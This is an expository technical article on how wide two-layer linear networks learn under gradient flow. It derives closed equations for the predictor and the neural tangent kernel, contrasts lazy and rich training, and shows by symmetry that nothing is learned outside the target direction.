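# How wide two-layer linear networks learn: kernel alignment with the target direction under gradient flow

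## What is a wide two-layer linear network, and how can it learn features?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, or neurons, and training adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between them. In most networks each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its signal, but a linear network omits that function. In a two-layer linear network, one set of weights maps the input to a hidden layer and a second set maps the hidden layer to the output. The whole network therefore computes a linear function of its input, the same kind of function that ordinary linear regression fits. Its training differs from linear regression because the two sets of weights multiply each other, so they follow nonlinear equations. The hidden layer's response to inputs can also change while the network learns its task, which is called feature learning.

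When the hidden layer is very wide, random differences between neurons average out. If the input coordinates are also uncorrelated and the target is linear, two numbers are enough to follow training: how much of the target the network has learned, and how strongly a matrix called the kernel favours the target's direction. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan solved this case with dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a very wide network with averages over one typical neuron. They solved it for a fixed set of training examples in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), and for an unlimited supply of fresh inputs in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023).

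*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the study of linear networks to physicists' study of the harmonic oscillator. In both cases, theorists can solve the equations, and the solutions give intuition for systems that nobody can solve. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) studied linear networks because these are simpler than nonlinear ones but still have non-trivial training dynamics and learn features.

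### The model and its training

Let the input x be a vector of D numbers, and let the hidden layer have N neurons. Neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and a single output weight aᵢ. Its activation, or feature, is the number wᵢ·x. The network's output is

f(x) = (1/(γN)) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ·x).

The constant γ is the feature-learning strength. We can write the network as f(x) = β·x, where the predictor β = (1/(γN)) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ combines the weights into one vector.

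The weights are initially drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The products aᵢwᵢ then point in random directions and largely cancel when added. Each component of their sum has a typical size of √N, so each component of β starts with a size of about 1/(γ√N), which is 0.01 for γ = 1 and 10,000 neurons. At infinite width, the network's output starts at exactly zero, although few individual weights are near zero.

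The task is to reproduce a linear target y = β⋆·x. The inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, and with identity covariance it reduces to

L = ½ |β⋆ − β|².

An error in one direction therefore adds as much to the loss as an equal error in any other. Any preference for particular directions that appears later must come from the target and the training, not from the inputs.

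Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight a small step downhill, again and again. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which each weight θ follows a differential equation in time t:

dθ/dt = −Nγ² ∂L/∂θ.

The learning rate Nγ² compensates for small gradients, which arise because the output depends on each weight only through the small factor 1/(γN). With this learning rate, the initial speed at which a wide network's loss falls doesn't depend on N or γ, so later differences between networks with different γ reflect how their features move.

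### Why the training is nonlinear

A single neuron with scalar weights already shows the effect. Take f(x) = awx, a target slope of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The loss is ½(1 − aw)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = w(1 − aw),  dw/dt = a(1 − aw).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. For the slope p = aw, the only thing that matters to the output, the product rule gives

dp/dt = (a² + w²)(1 − p).

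A one-layer model f(x) = px would follow dp/dt = 1 − p, and its error would decay exponentially. In the two-layer version, the right-hand side is multiplied by a² + w², which changes as the weights change.

Suppose both weights start at 0.1. The slope starts at 0.01 and the factor at 0.02, so the slope barely changes at first. By the end both weights equal 1 and the factor has grown a hundredfold, to 2. The learning curve is S-shaped. The neuron takes about 2.3 units of time to reach half the target slope and another 2.3 to reach 99 percent of it. A one-layer model with the same initial slope takes 0.7 units to get halfway and another 3.9 to reach 99 percent. If both weights start at exactly zero, the two-layer neuron never moves, even though its slope is far from the target. This point is a saddle of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions.

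If the same neuron starts at a = 10 and w = 0, the factor begins at 100 and ends at 100.02. To fit the target, w only has to grow to about 0.1, while a hardly changes, and the error decays almost exactly as it would in a linear model. So training with the product form can be nonlinear, but it doesn't have to be. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) found this pattern in exact solutions for linear networks, where comparable weights in the two layers give S-shaped learning curves and a large imbalance gives exponential ones.

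A network can be linear in its inputs or in its parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, point out that deep linear networks are linear in their inputs but not in their parameters. They studied nonlinear networks, which at large width and under a common scaling behave linearly in the parameters but remain nonlinear in the inputs.

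### The neural tangent kernel

The factor a² + w² has a counterpart in the full network. Suppose the network trains on an input x′ and its output there is too low. Each weight moves in proportion to the error and to its own influence on f(x′). Those movements also change the output at any other input x, by an amount that depends on each weight's influence on f(x). Adding up over all weights gives the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

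K(x, x′) = Nγ² Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ).

The output f(x) then changes at a rate df(x)/dt equal to the average of K(x, x′)[y(x′) − f(x′)] over x′. When K(x, x′) is large, learning on x′ strongly affects the output at x.

For the linear network the derivatives take one line each. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is (wᵢ·x)/(γN), and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢx/(γN). Substituting them, the factors of γ cancel and one factor of 1/N survives:

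K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² (x·x′)] = xᵀ M x′,

M = ⟨wwᵀ⟩ + ⟨a²⟩ I.

Angle brackets stand for an average over neurons, and I is the identity matrix. A kernel is in general a function of every pair of inputs, but here it reduces to a D×D matrix, the weight-product kernel M(t).

The kernel has two parts, one from training each layer. The first part, ⟨wwᵀ⟩, contains only input weights but comes from training the output weights, because the influence of aᵢ on the output is the activation wᵢ·x. This part is the feature kernel, and xᵀ⟨wwᵀ⟩x′ measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to x and x′. The second part, ⟨a²⟩I, comes from training the input weights, whose influence on the output is scaled by aᵢ. If only the output weights were trained, the second part would disappear and the first would stay constant, so training would reduce to linear regression on a fixed set of random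 features.

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan wrote the kernel of a network of any depth in the same way, as a sum with one term for each layer of weights. Each term is the product of a feature kernel from below those weights and a gradient kernel from above them. In the two-layer linear case, the gradient kernel is the single number ⟨a²⟩.

Many authors leave the learning rate out of the kernel. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) does this, so its tangent kernel scales as 1/γ². With the learning rate included, M starts at 2I for every γ, because Gaussian weights of variance one give ⟨wwᵀ⟩ = I and ⟨a²⟩ = 1 at infinite width. The initial kernel is therefore 2x·x′, which treats all directions alike. After that, the error and M each affect how the other changes, as described by two coupled equations of motion.

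### Lazy and rich training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gave the standard definition of lazy training. It compares a model with its linearization, the first-order approximation of its output as a function of the weights around their starting values. The two follow nearly the same path early in any training run, and training is lazy if they stay close until the end. For the two-layer linear network, linearizing means holding M at 2I, so every component of the error decays as e^(−2t). In the rich regime, the features change substantially and M changes with them. *Get rich quick* (2024) lists the usual signs: a tangent kernel that evolves, paths that pass near saddle points, and S-shaped learning curves.

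Which regime a wide network falls into depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Replace 1/(γN) for a moment by an arbitrary factor c. To fit the target, the predictor has to change by about b⋆, the length of β⋆. If each neuron's weights move by an amount δ, and gradient descent moves the neurons in a coordinated way, as it does, then the predictor changes by roughly cNδ. Setting this equal to b⋆ gives

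δ ≈ b⋆/(cN).

The common choice c = 1/√N, usually called the NTK parameterization, keeps the initial output at a moderate size at any width and gives δ ≈ b⋆/√N. With 10,000 neurons and b⋆ = 1, weights of typical size 1 move by about 0.01. As the width goes to infinity, each weight's movement shrinks to zero, but the network still fits the target because the small changes add up across neurons. The choice c = 1/(γN) instead gives δ ≈ γb⋆, which does not shrink as N grows, because the output factor is so small that the neurons must move appreciably to fit the target.

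The estimate is crude and assumes that the weights do not grow much, but a rigorous result agrees with it. Chizat and colleagues proved that two-layer networks become lazy whenever the product cN grows without limit as the network widens, and they identified c proportional to 1/N as the critical case. In their 2022 paper, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that only c proportional to 1/N allows feature learning in the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues measured the freezing directly in networks with three hidden layers, which they trained under the 1/√N scaling on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights shrank as 1/√N.

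With the factor 1/(γN), small γ gives lazy training and large γ gives rich training, at any width. Setting γ proportional to 1/√N recovers the NTK parameterization, as Bordelon and Pehlevan noted in 2023, so the frozen network is a special case of the same family. The initial predictor has size 1/(γ√N) per component, so it diverges if γ goes to zero while N stays fixed. The usual remedy is to subtract the network's initial output so that the predictor starts at zero.

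In the linear problem, both regimes reach the same predictor, β = β⋆, but they take different paths and end with different kernels. In nonlinear networks, the regime can also affect performance. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks became less accurate as they pushed them into the lazy regime. Atanasov and colleagues varied γ over ten orders of magnitude on several architectures, with fresh data at every step, and found that large γ usually matched or beat γ = 1 if training ran long enough. Earlier studies that trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset had found the opposite, so we can't assume that richer training is better in general.

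### Large γ and small initial weights

Many papers on linear networks have no γ in them and speak of small initial weights instead. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the proof is a change of variables. Divide every weight by √γ, writing ã = a/√γ and w̃ = w/√γ. The product aw equals γãw̃, so the γ in the output factor cancels:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ãᵢ (w̃ᵢ·x).

The rescaled weights ã = a/√γ and w̃ = w/√γ start with standard deviation 1/√γ. Under gradient flow, the original output weights obey da/dt = γ w·(β⋆ − β), and dividing by √γ gives dã/dt = γ w̃·(β⋆ − β). The input weights behave the same way. The remaining γ only changes the speed of training, and measuring time as τ = γt removes it.

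So at every width, a network with strength γ and unit initial weights is exactly equivalent to one with strength 1, initial weights of size 1/√γ, and a clock that runs γ times faster. A strength of γ = 100 corresponds to initial weights of about 0.1, the size that produced the single neuron's S-shaped curve, and γ = 0.01 corresponds to initial weights of about 10.

Chizat and colleagues stated the general version. If multiplying all of a model's weights by λ multiplies its output by λ^q, then rescaling the initial weights by λ has the same effect as rescaling the output by λ^q. Two-layer linear networks have q = 2, hence the square root. In *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) used an output factor α/N, so their α corresponds to 1/γ. They showed that α controls how fast the kernel evolves and that the kernel is fixed in the limit of large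 α. They described α as a larger initialization of the output weights alone. Splitting the factor evenly between the layers, as above, lets both layers keep the same learning rate.

The loss of a wide network starts to fall at a rate that does not depend on γ in time t but is γ times smaller in time τ, so a network with small initial weights appears to sit on a long plateau when training is measured in τ. Whether rich networks count as fast or slow learners therefore depends partly on the learning-rate convention. τ is still the natural choice for comparing very rich networks, because Atanasov and colleagues found that networks with different large γ have very similar early dynamics in τ. These dynamics include silent alignment, in which the kernel turns toward the target before the loss has fallen much.

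### Kernel alignment

To say how far a kernel has turned toward the target one needs a score. The standard choice treats matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Bordelon and Pehlevan used this cosine in 2022 to compare predicted kernels with measured ones. For alignment with the target, the second matrix is β⋆β⋆ᵀ, which has rank one and responds only to the target direction:

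A(M) = Tr(M β⋆β⋆ᵀ) / (‖M‖ ‖β⋆β⋆ᵀ‖).

Here Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If u is the unit vector along β⋆, the formula simplifies to A(M) = uᵀMu/‖M‖. Multiplying M by a positive constant leaves A(M) unchanged, so a kernel that grows by the same factor in every direction gains no alignment.

Take D = 2 and a target along the first axis, so that u = (1, 0). At the start M is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, and

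A = 2/√(2² + 2²) ≈ 0.71.

Suppose that training then triples the mean squared input weight along the target, leaves the one perpendicular to it at 1, and triples ⟨a²⟩ as well. The feature kernel now has diagonal entries 3 and 1, and adding ⟨a²⟩ = 3 to both gives M the entries 6 and 4. The alignment of M rises to 6/√(36 + 16) ≈ 0.83, and that of the feature kernel alone rises to 3/√(9 + 1) ≈ 0.95. M is less aligned because the output weights add the same amount to every direction, which makes the relative difference between its entries smaller. Interpreting a reported alignment therefore requires knowing which kernel it refers to. It also requires knowing the number of dimensions D, because a kernel that treats all directions equally has an alignment of 1/√D, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred.

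## How do the network's map and its kernel evolve together?

At the start of training, the weight-product kernel M is 2I and favours no direction, so any alignment with the target must come from later changes in M. Since M is an average over neurons, we can derive those changes from the equations that each neuron follows, which also give the motion of the predictor β. The result is two equations in which only β and M change and the target β⋆ is fixed.

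### How one neuron moves

Let r = β⋆ − β be the error vector, so that the loss is L = ½|r|². A small change dβ in the predictor changes the loss by −r·dβ. Since β = (1/(γN)) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, the gradients with respect to one neuron's weights are

∂L/∂aᵢ = −(r·wᵢ)/(γN),  ∂L/∂wᵢ = −aᵢ r/(γN).

Gradient flow multiplies these by −Nγ², which gives the neuron equations:

daᵢ/dt = γ r·wᵢ,  dwᵢ/dt = γ aᵢ r.

Each neuron's output weight aᵢ grows when its input weights wᵢ point along the error. The input weights move along the error if aᵢ is positive and against it if aᵢ is negative. The network's output depends only on the products aᵢwᵢ, which shift toward the error in both cases because the two negative signs cancel when aᵢ is negative. Positive and negative output weights are equally common at the start, so the average input weight vector stays at zero in a very wide network. Training changes the spread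 of the weights and the correlation between the layers.

The neurons affect each other only through r, which contains the sum over all of them. If we knew r at every time, we could solve for each neuron separately.

The vector r has a simple form because the inputs are uncorrelated. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general version for a finite dataset, in which the vector Σxy − Σβ drives the weights. Here Σxy is the correlation between inputs and targets, and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. When Σ = I and the target is linear, this vector reduces to β⋆ − β.

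### From neurons to two matrix equations

To find how β moves, apply the product rule to aᵢwᵢ:

d(aᵢwᵢ)/dt = γ (r·wᵢ) wᵢ + γ aᵢ² r = γ (wᵢwᵢᵀ + aᵢ² I) r.

The second step only rewrites (r·wᵢ)wᵢ as the matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ acting on r. Now average over neurons. On the left, ⟨aw⟩ equals γβ by definition, and on the right the average of the bracket is M. Dividing by γ leaves

dβ/dt = M(β⋆ − β).

The two parts of M need the same treatment. For a single neuron,

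d(wᵢwᵢᵀ)/dt = γ aᵢ (r wᵢᵀ + wᵢ rᵀ),  d(aᵢ²)/dt = 2γ aᵢ (wᵢ·r).

Every term on the right contains the product aᵢwᵢ exactly once, and its average is again γβ. So

d⟨wwᵀ⟩/dt = γ² (βrᵀ + rβᵀ),  d⟨a²⟩/dt = 2γ² β·r.

Adding the first to the second times I, and writing out r, gives the equation for the kernel:

dM/dt = γ² [β(β⋆ − β)ᵀ + (β⋆ − β)βᵀ] + 2γ² β·(β⋆ − β) I.

Bordelon and Pehlevan gave this pair of equations in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Their printed kernel equation has the term β(β⋆ − β)ᵀ twice, but the second copy should be transposed, as it is here, because M is symmetric by construction and its rate of change must be symmetric too. The two versions agree at infinite width, where β and the error are parallel.

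The pair is closed, meaning that the current β and M determine how both change next. With 100 input coordinates and 10,000 neurons, the network has 1,010,000 weights, but 5,150 numbers are enough to predict its learning curve exactly. These are the 100 components of the predictor β and the 5,050 independent entries of the symmetric matrix M.

The equations are also simpler in terms of β and M, where they are at most quadratic. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) pointed out that the weights of a two-layer linear network obey coupled equations with up to cubic interactions. The cubic terms appear in the neuron equations because r contains β, which is a sum of products of two weights and multiplies a third.

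In the linear network, each neuron's velocity is linear in its own weights once r is known, so differentiating a product of two weights gives products of two weights again. A nonlinear activation would break this closure. If each neuron squared its signal, for example, the output would depend on averages of a(w·x)², and therefore on the matrix ⟨awwᵀ⟩, whose entries are averages of products of three weights. Differentiating these gives products of four weights, differentiating those gives products of five, and so on indefinitely. The derivation also works for losses other than squared error, with r replaced by −∂L/∂β, as long as the loss is differentiable and depends on the network only through β.

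### What each term does

In the predictor equation, M converts the error into motion. If M is a multiple of the identity, β heads straight for β⋆. Otherwise the error shrinks faster along directions where M is large. If v is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, then at that moment the error along v decays at rate m. The loss itself obeys

dL/dt = −rᵀMr,

and M has no negative eigenvalues, because it is an average of squares. Under gradient flow the loss therefore never rises, however the kernel changes.

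The bracketed term in the kernel equation comes from the input weights and changes the feature kernel. Where β and the error point the same way, the network has learned part of the target but still underestimates it, and the term strengthens the kernel along that direction. The term weakens the kernel in directions where the network has overshot, because β and the error have opposite signs there.

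The last term comes from the output weights and adds the same amount in every direction, including those unrelated to the target. Its size is tied to that of the bracket because the neuron equations make aᵢ² and |wᵢ|² grow at the same rate, 2γaᵢ(wᵢ·r), so each neuron's aᵢ² − |wᵢ|² stays constant during training. But the growth of |wᵢ|² is divided among the input directions according to β and r, while the growth of aᵢ² adds in full to every direction.

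Here is a case with numbers. Take two dimensions, γ = 1 and β⋆ = (1, 0), and suppose that the predictor has reached (0.5, 0.2). It is halfway to the target and has also picked up a wrong component of 0.2, as a network of finite width might. The error is (0.5, −0.2), and β·r = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The bracket works out to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and −0.08. It strengthens the target direction and slightly weakens the wrong one. The output weights add 0.42 to both entries, so

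dM/dt = diag(0.92, 0.34).

The kernel grows in both directions, but nearly three times as fast along the target. (In the printed version of the equation, the off-diagonal entries would be −0.2 and 0.2, which no symmetric matrix can have.)

### The feedback loop

The error drives changes in the predictor, and the kernel sets how fast the predictor changes in each direction. The predictor and the remaining error together change the kernel. Every term of dM/dt contains both β and r, so the kernel changes only while the network has learned something and some error remains.

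At the start β is zero, and so is dM/dt, although the error is as large as it will ever be. The predictor has to move first. With M = 2I, it begins as β ≈ 2tβ⋆. Putting this into the kernel equation and integrating gives, for small t,

M ≈ 2I + 2γ²t² (β⋆β⋆ᵀ + b⋆² I).

Early in training, the predictor grows in proportion to t and the kernel's change grows in proportion to t². The kernel gains 4γ²b⋆²t² along the target and half as much in every perpendicular direction. Late in training, r goes to zero and the kernel stops changing, but it does not return to 2I, and its final value depends on the path the predictor took.

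The factor γ² sets the strength of the loop. It multiplies the whole kernel equation and doesn't appear in the predictor equation. When γ is close to zero, the loop has almost no effect and training is lazy. In numerical solutions with b⋆ = 1 and γ = 1, the predictor covers about 18 percent of the distance to the target by t = 0.1, while the kernel along the target grows by less than 2 percent. With γ = 10, the predictor covers about 28 percent in the same time and the kernel along the target triples.

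In their 2023 paper, Bordelon and Pehlevan credit the infinite-width alignment dynamics to their 2022 paper and to *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021), which they wrote with Alexander Atanasov. The 2021 paper studied how the NTK evolves in two-layer linear networks with small initial weights. Including γ extends the description to the full range between that case and lazy training.

### The equations are exact at any width

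The derivation did not assume a large N. The angle brackets can stand for an average over the network's N neurons. Then γβ = ⟨aw⟩ is the definition of the predictor, and the product rule holds for each neuron separately, so the two matrix equations are exact for any N, including N = 1. For one neuron with scalar weights and γ = 1, the predictor equation reduces to the slope equation derived earlier.

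Infinite width matters only for the starting values. The entries of β(0) and M(0) are averages of N independent random numbers, so by the law of large numbers they settle at fixed values as N grows:

β(0) = 0,  M(0) = 2I.

At finite N, the initial predictor and kernel both differ slightly from these values. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix M(0) vary around 2 by about 2/√N, and the off-diagonal entries vary around 0 by about 1/√N. For 10,000 neurons, that is 0.02 and 0.01. Training adds no further randomness, because the loss is an average over the whole input distribution, not over sampled examples. Over any fixed training time, solutions that start close enough together stay close, so wider networks follow the infinite-width solution more closely.

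This argument holds only if D stays fixed as N grows. Each component of the initial predictor β(0) may be tiny, but there are D of them, and the squared length of β(0) is about D/(γ²N). If γ = 1 and D = N, β(0) has a length of about 1, the same as a target with b⋆ = 1. The random deviations at finite N are then no longer a small correction.

Two networks with the same γ and the same initial β and M have identical learning curves, even if their widths and individual weights differ. A small network with hand-chosen weights can therefore reproduce the infinite-width curve exactly. For D = 2, three neurons are enough. The first has an input weight of √3 on coordinate one, the second has an input weight of √3 on coordinate two, the third has an output weight of √3, and all other weights are zero. These weights give ⟨wwᵀ⟩ = I, ⟨a²⟩ = 1 and ⟨aw⟩ = 0, the same averages as in an infinitely wide Gaussian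 network. The same construction works with D + 1 neurons in D dimensions. A large width provides a way to get these averages from random weights.

### How dynamical mean field theory gets there

Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the equations by a more general method, dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), which uses the randomness of the initial weights to calculate the probability of each possible history of the network's averages. For the two-layer linear network, this is the history of β throughout training. The probability has the form exp(NS), where the function S, called the action, does not grow with N. When N is very large, even a small difference in S makes one history overwhelmingly more probable than another, and in the limit only one remains. To find it, one solves for the point where S is stationary.

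At that point β satisfies

β(t) = (1/γ) ⟨a(t)w(t)⟩,

which looks like the old definition, but the brackets now mean an average over one typical neuron. Its initial weights are independent standard Gaussians, and it moves according to the neuron equations. The condition is circular: the history of β determines how the typical neuron moves, and averaging over its possible starting weights has to give back the same history of β. Physicists call such a condition self-consistent.

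For nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) found the kernels numerically. They guessed the kernels, sampled many typical neurons, recomputed the kernels from the samples and repeated. This usually converged after about 15 rounds for a network with three hidden layers. Linear networks need no sampling because, for a given history of β, each neuron's weights at time t are a linear function of its Gaussian initial weights. The weights therefore stay Gaussian with mean zero throughout training, and their second moments ⟨wwᵀ⟩, ⟨a²⟩ and ⟨aw⟩ fully determine their distribution. Differentiating these moments with respect to time gives the same two matrix equations as before.

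For a general network, DMFT has to track kernels that compare the hidden layer at time t with the hidden layer at another time s, because there is a random matrix between two hidden layers. The matrix's initial values act on changing activations, so they produce a random signal that also changes and is correlated across time. Training sends gradients backward through the transpose of the same matrix, so DMFT also needs response functions, which measure how the forward and backward signals affect each other.

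A two-layer network has no such matrix. Its initial input weights act on x, which never changes, and its output weights connect directly to the output. The random part of each neuron is therefore constant in time, there are no response functions, and the neuron obeys an ordinary differential equation. The output's rate of change at time t involves the kernel only at that time, so equal-time kernels are enough. For P training examples and T time steps, the general method stores on the order of P²T² kernel entries. With 100 examples and 1,000 steps, that is 10 billion entries, compared with 10,000 for an equal-time kernel at any one moment.

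In both papers, Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation of DMFT is not a rigorous proof. This matters little for the two-layer linear network, because the product rule and the law of large numbers give the same equations without DMFT. But DMFT also covers deeper and nonlinear networks, and expanding around the stationary point gives the random deviations at finite N.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) wrote the equations in a different form, for a fixed set of P training examples. They tracked the hidden activations on each example instead of the input weights, and found that the equations close for any inputs and targets. If the examples are whitened, so that they are orthogonal and of equal length, the result matches the one above term by term. The vector of P outputs replaces β, the vector of P targets replaces β⋆, and the P×P kernel between examples replaces M.

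### Closed equations can still be hard to solve

Other exact treatments of linear networks also work with products of weights. *From Lazy to Rich* combines the two layers' weights into one matrix and multiplies it by its transpose, which collects the second moments in a single matrix. When the inputs are whitened and the starting weights satisfy a balance condition between the layers, this product follows a matrix Riccati equation, which is at most quadratic in the unknown matrix. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) uses the same type of equation for networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the weights. It converts the Riccati equation into a pair of linear equations and solves them with a matrix exponential.

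The dynamics are harder to solve when directions mix. If M has off-diagonal entries, an error in one direction moves the predictor in another, which changes M again. *Get rich quick* analyzes a network with as many outputs as hidden neurons, where this problem arises. The network's Riccati equation has no easy solution unless the evolving matrix and a matrix built from the target share their eigenvectors, in which case the equation splits into separate scalar ones. For a single output at infinite width, the random initialization gives M(0) = 2I. Every vector is an eigenvector of this matrix, including β⋆, so the target direction starts out uncoupled from all the others.

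## Why does the network learn nothing outside the target direction?

The target direction starts out uncoupled from the others, and at infinite width it stays that way throughout training. Split the predictor into two parts,

β(t) = b(t) u + β⊥(t),

where u is the unit vector along β⋆ and β⊥ is perpendicular to it. The off-target part β⊥ is exactly zero at every time t. It does not start at some positive size and decay. The output is therefore f(x) = (b/b⋆) y(x), the correct answer multiplied by the same fraction for every input. When b reaches half of b⋆, the network outputs half the correct answer everywhere.

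β⊥ starts at its correct value, zero, but training could still move it away if M coupled u to the other directions. For example, suppose that β⋆ = (1, 0) in two dimensions and that M had 2 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. At β = 0 the predictor equation would give dβ/dt = Mβ⋆ = (2, 0.5), so the network would learn a wrong second component and have to unlearn it later. A proof has to show that training never creates such a coupling.

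### The symmetry argument

Let R be a rotation of the input space that leaves β⋆ fixed. In three dimensions, this is a rotation about the axis through β⋆. Suppose we apply R to the input weights of every neuron and keep the output weights the same. The initial distribution of weights doesn't change, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. The loss doesn't change either, because |β⋆ − Rβ| = |R(β⋆ − β)| = |β⋆ − β|. If a neuron (a, w) satisfies the neuron equations with error r, then (a, Rw) satisfies them with error Rr.

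The rotated network therefore also solves the equations, with the same starting distribution as the original. The equations have only one solution for each starting distribution, so the two networks have the same predictor, and Rβ(t) = β(t). In three or more dimensions, only multiples of β⋆ stay fixed under every such rotation, so β(t) lies along β⋆.

In two dimensions, the only rotation that fixes β⋆ is the identity, so the argument needs a reflection. Let T keep u fixed and reverse every vector perpendicular to it. Like R, T preserves the initial distribution and the loss, so Tβ = β. This gives β⊥ = −β⊥, so β⊥ = 0. T alone is enough to show this in any dimension. Applying the same symmetry to the kernel gives TMT = M, so u is an eigenvector of M. The rotations also imply that all off-target directions share a single eigenvalue.

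Hajjar and Chizat (2022) proved a general version in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*. If an orthogonal map leaves both the target function and the input distribution unchanged, gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network preserves that symmetry in the weights and the predictor. The theorem holds for any activation function for which the flow has a unique solution. At finite width the symmetry is only approximate, because rotating 1,000 random weight vectors gives a different set of vectors.

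In a nonlinear network, the same symmetry guarantees only that the output depends on the off-target part x⊥ of the input through its length, so x⊥ can still affect the prediction. Hajjar and Chizat trained 1,024 neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative signals with zero, on 20-dimensional inputs. The target was the length of the input's projection onto a five-dimensional subspace. During training the output also depended on the input's distance from that subspace, although this dependence faded with time. In a linear network, the off-target contribution is β⊥·x⊥, which takes opposite values at x⊥ and −x⊥. The symmetry requires these values to be equal because x⊥ and −x⊥ have the same length, so both must be zero.

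ReLU networks do share the linear result when the target is linear. Hajjar and Chizat showed that if the target is odd, meaning y(−x) = −y(x), an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms computes a linear function throughout training. The output weights must start symmetric around zero, and the inputs must be spread uniformly over a sphere. Every linear target is odd, so the predictor for a linear target is linear. It is also symmetric about β⋆, so its off-target part vanishes.

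### Checking the equations directly

Symmetry about β⋆ isn't the full explanation, because the three hand-chosen neurons that reproduce the infinite-width learning curve in two dimensions generally lack it, yet their predictor always stays along the target direction. A direct check of the two matrix equations covers this case too.

Suppose that at some moment β = bu and Mu = mu. The error is then (b⋆ − b)u, and the equations become

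dβ/dt = m(b⋆ − b) u,

dM/dt = 2γ² b(b⋆ − b)(uuᵀ + I).

At the start, the predictor β(0) = 0 is a multiple of u, and u is an eigenvector of M(0) = 2I. Training preserves both properties, because the predictor moves along u and the change in M also has u as an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 4γ²b(b⋆ − b).

This check shows that β stays on the line through β⋆ in one solution. There are no other solutions, because the right-hand sides of the matrix equations are polynomials in the entries of β and M, and differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides have only one solution from each starting point. Other differential equations can have several. For example, if x starts at 0, both x = 0 and x = t²/4 solve dx/dt = √x.

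Bordelon and Pehlevan used this structure in 2023, noting that β⋆ is the only special eigenvector of M. In 2022, they had found that for a fixed set of whitened examples, the vector of training errors always points along the vector of targets, so every output is the same fraction of its target. If three examples have targets 3, −1 and 2 and the first output has reached 1.5, the other two must be at −0.5 and 1.

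### An example in three dimensions

Take γ = 1 and β⋆ = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and suppose that the predictor is halfway there, at (0.5, 1, 1). The error is also (0.5, 1, 1), and β·r = 2.25. The kernel equation gives

dM/dt =
[ 5  1  1 ]
[ 1  6.5  2 ]
[ 1  2  6.5 ].

The nonzero off-diagonal entries couple the three input coordinates, but the kernel still maps the target direction to itself, since multiplying this matrix by β⋆ gives (9, 18, 18), which is 9β⋆. The perpendicular vectors (0, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 0) are also eigenvectors, both with eigenvalue 4.5. The coupling keeps the predictor moving toward (1, 2, 2) as the kernel changes. "Off-target" means perpendicular to β⋆, and off-target directions need not be coordinate axes.

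### What the individual neurons do

Write each neuron's input weights as w = w_u u + w⊥, where w_u is the component along the target. With an error that points along u, the neuron equations become

da/dt = γ(b⋆ − b) w_u,  dw_u/dt = γ(b⋆ − b) a,  dw⊥/dt = 0.

The off-target weights stay frozen at their random initial values. They also have no effect on a or w_u, so a(t) depends only on a(0), w_u(0) and the history of b. All of these are independent of w⊥ at infinite width, which gives

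⟨a w⊥⟩ = ⟨a⟩⟨w⊥⟩ = 0.

Since γβ⊥ = ⟨aw⊥⟩, the off-target predictor β⊥ is zero, as the derivation assumed when it took the error to point along u. Again by uniqueness, this is the only solution.

In the three-dimensional example, if we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the target, the remaining error is (1.5, 0, 0). For a neuron with a = 1 and w = (0.5, 1.2, −0.7), the output weight grows at rate 0.75 and the first input weight at rate 1.5, while the other two input weights don't change. Among infinitely many random neurons there is, in effect, a partner with a = 1 and w = (0.5, −1.2, 0.7), whose weights change at the same rates. When both output weights have doubled to 2, the two neurons contribute (2.4, −1.4) and (−2.4, 1.4) to the off-target sum. These contributions are twice their initial size but still add up to zero.

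The hidden layer keeps off-target information. In 100 dimensions, a typical neuron's frozen part w⊥ has a length of about 10, compared with an initial on-target weight of about 1. Individual neurons keep responding to off-target inputs, and only the weighted sum at the output removes those responses.

*Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) has terms for this distinction. A distribution of weights is weakly invariant if a symmetry leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged, and strongly invariant if the symmetry leaves every neuron unchanged. The Gaussian weights here are weakly invariant under off-target rotations, but strong invariance would require w⊥ = 0 in every neuron. The paper proves that training at infinite width preserves either property when the data have the symmetry and the activations respect it. Starting the linear network with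 w⊥ = 0 would not change its learning curve, because w⊥ does not affect a or w_u.

### The off-target kernel still grows

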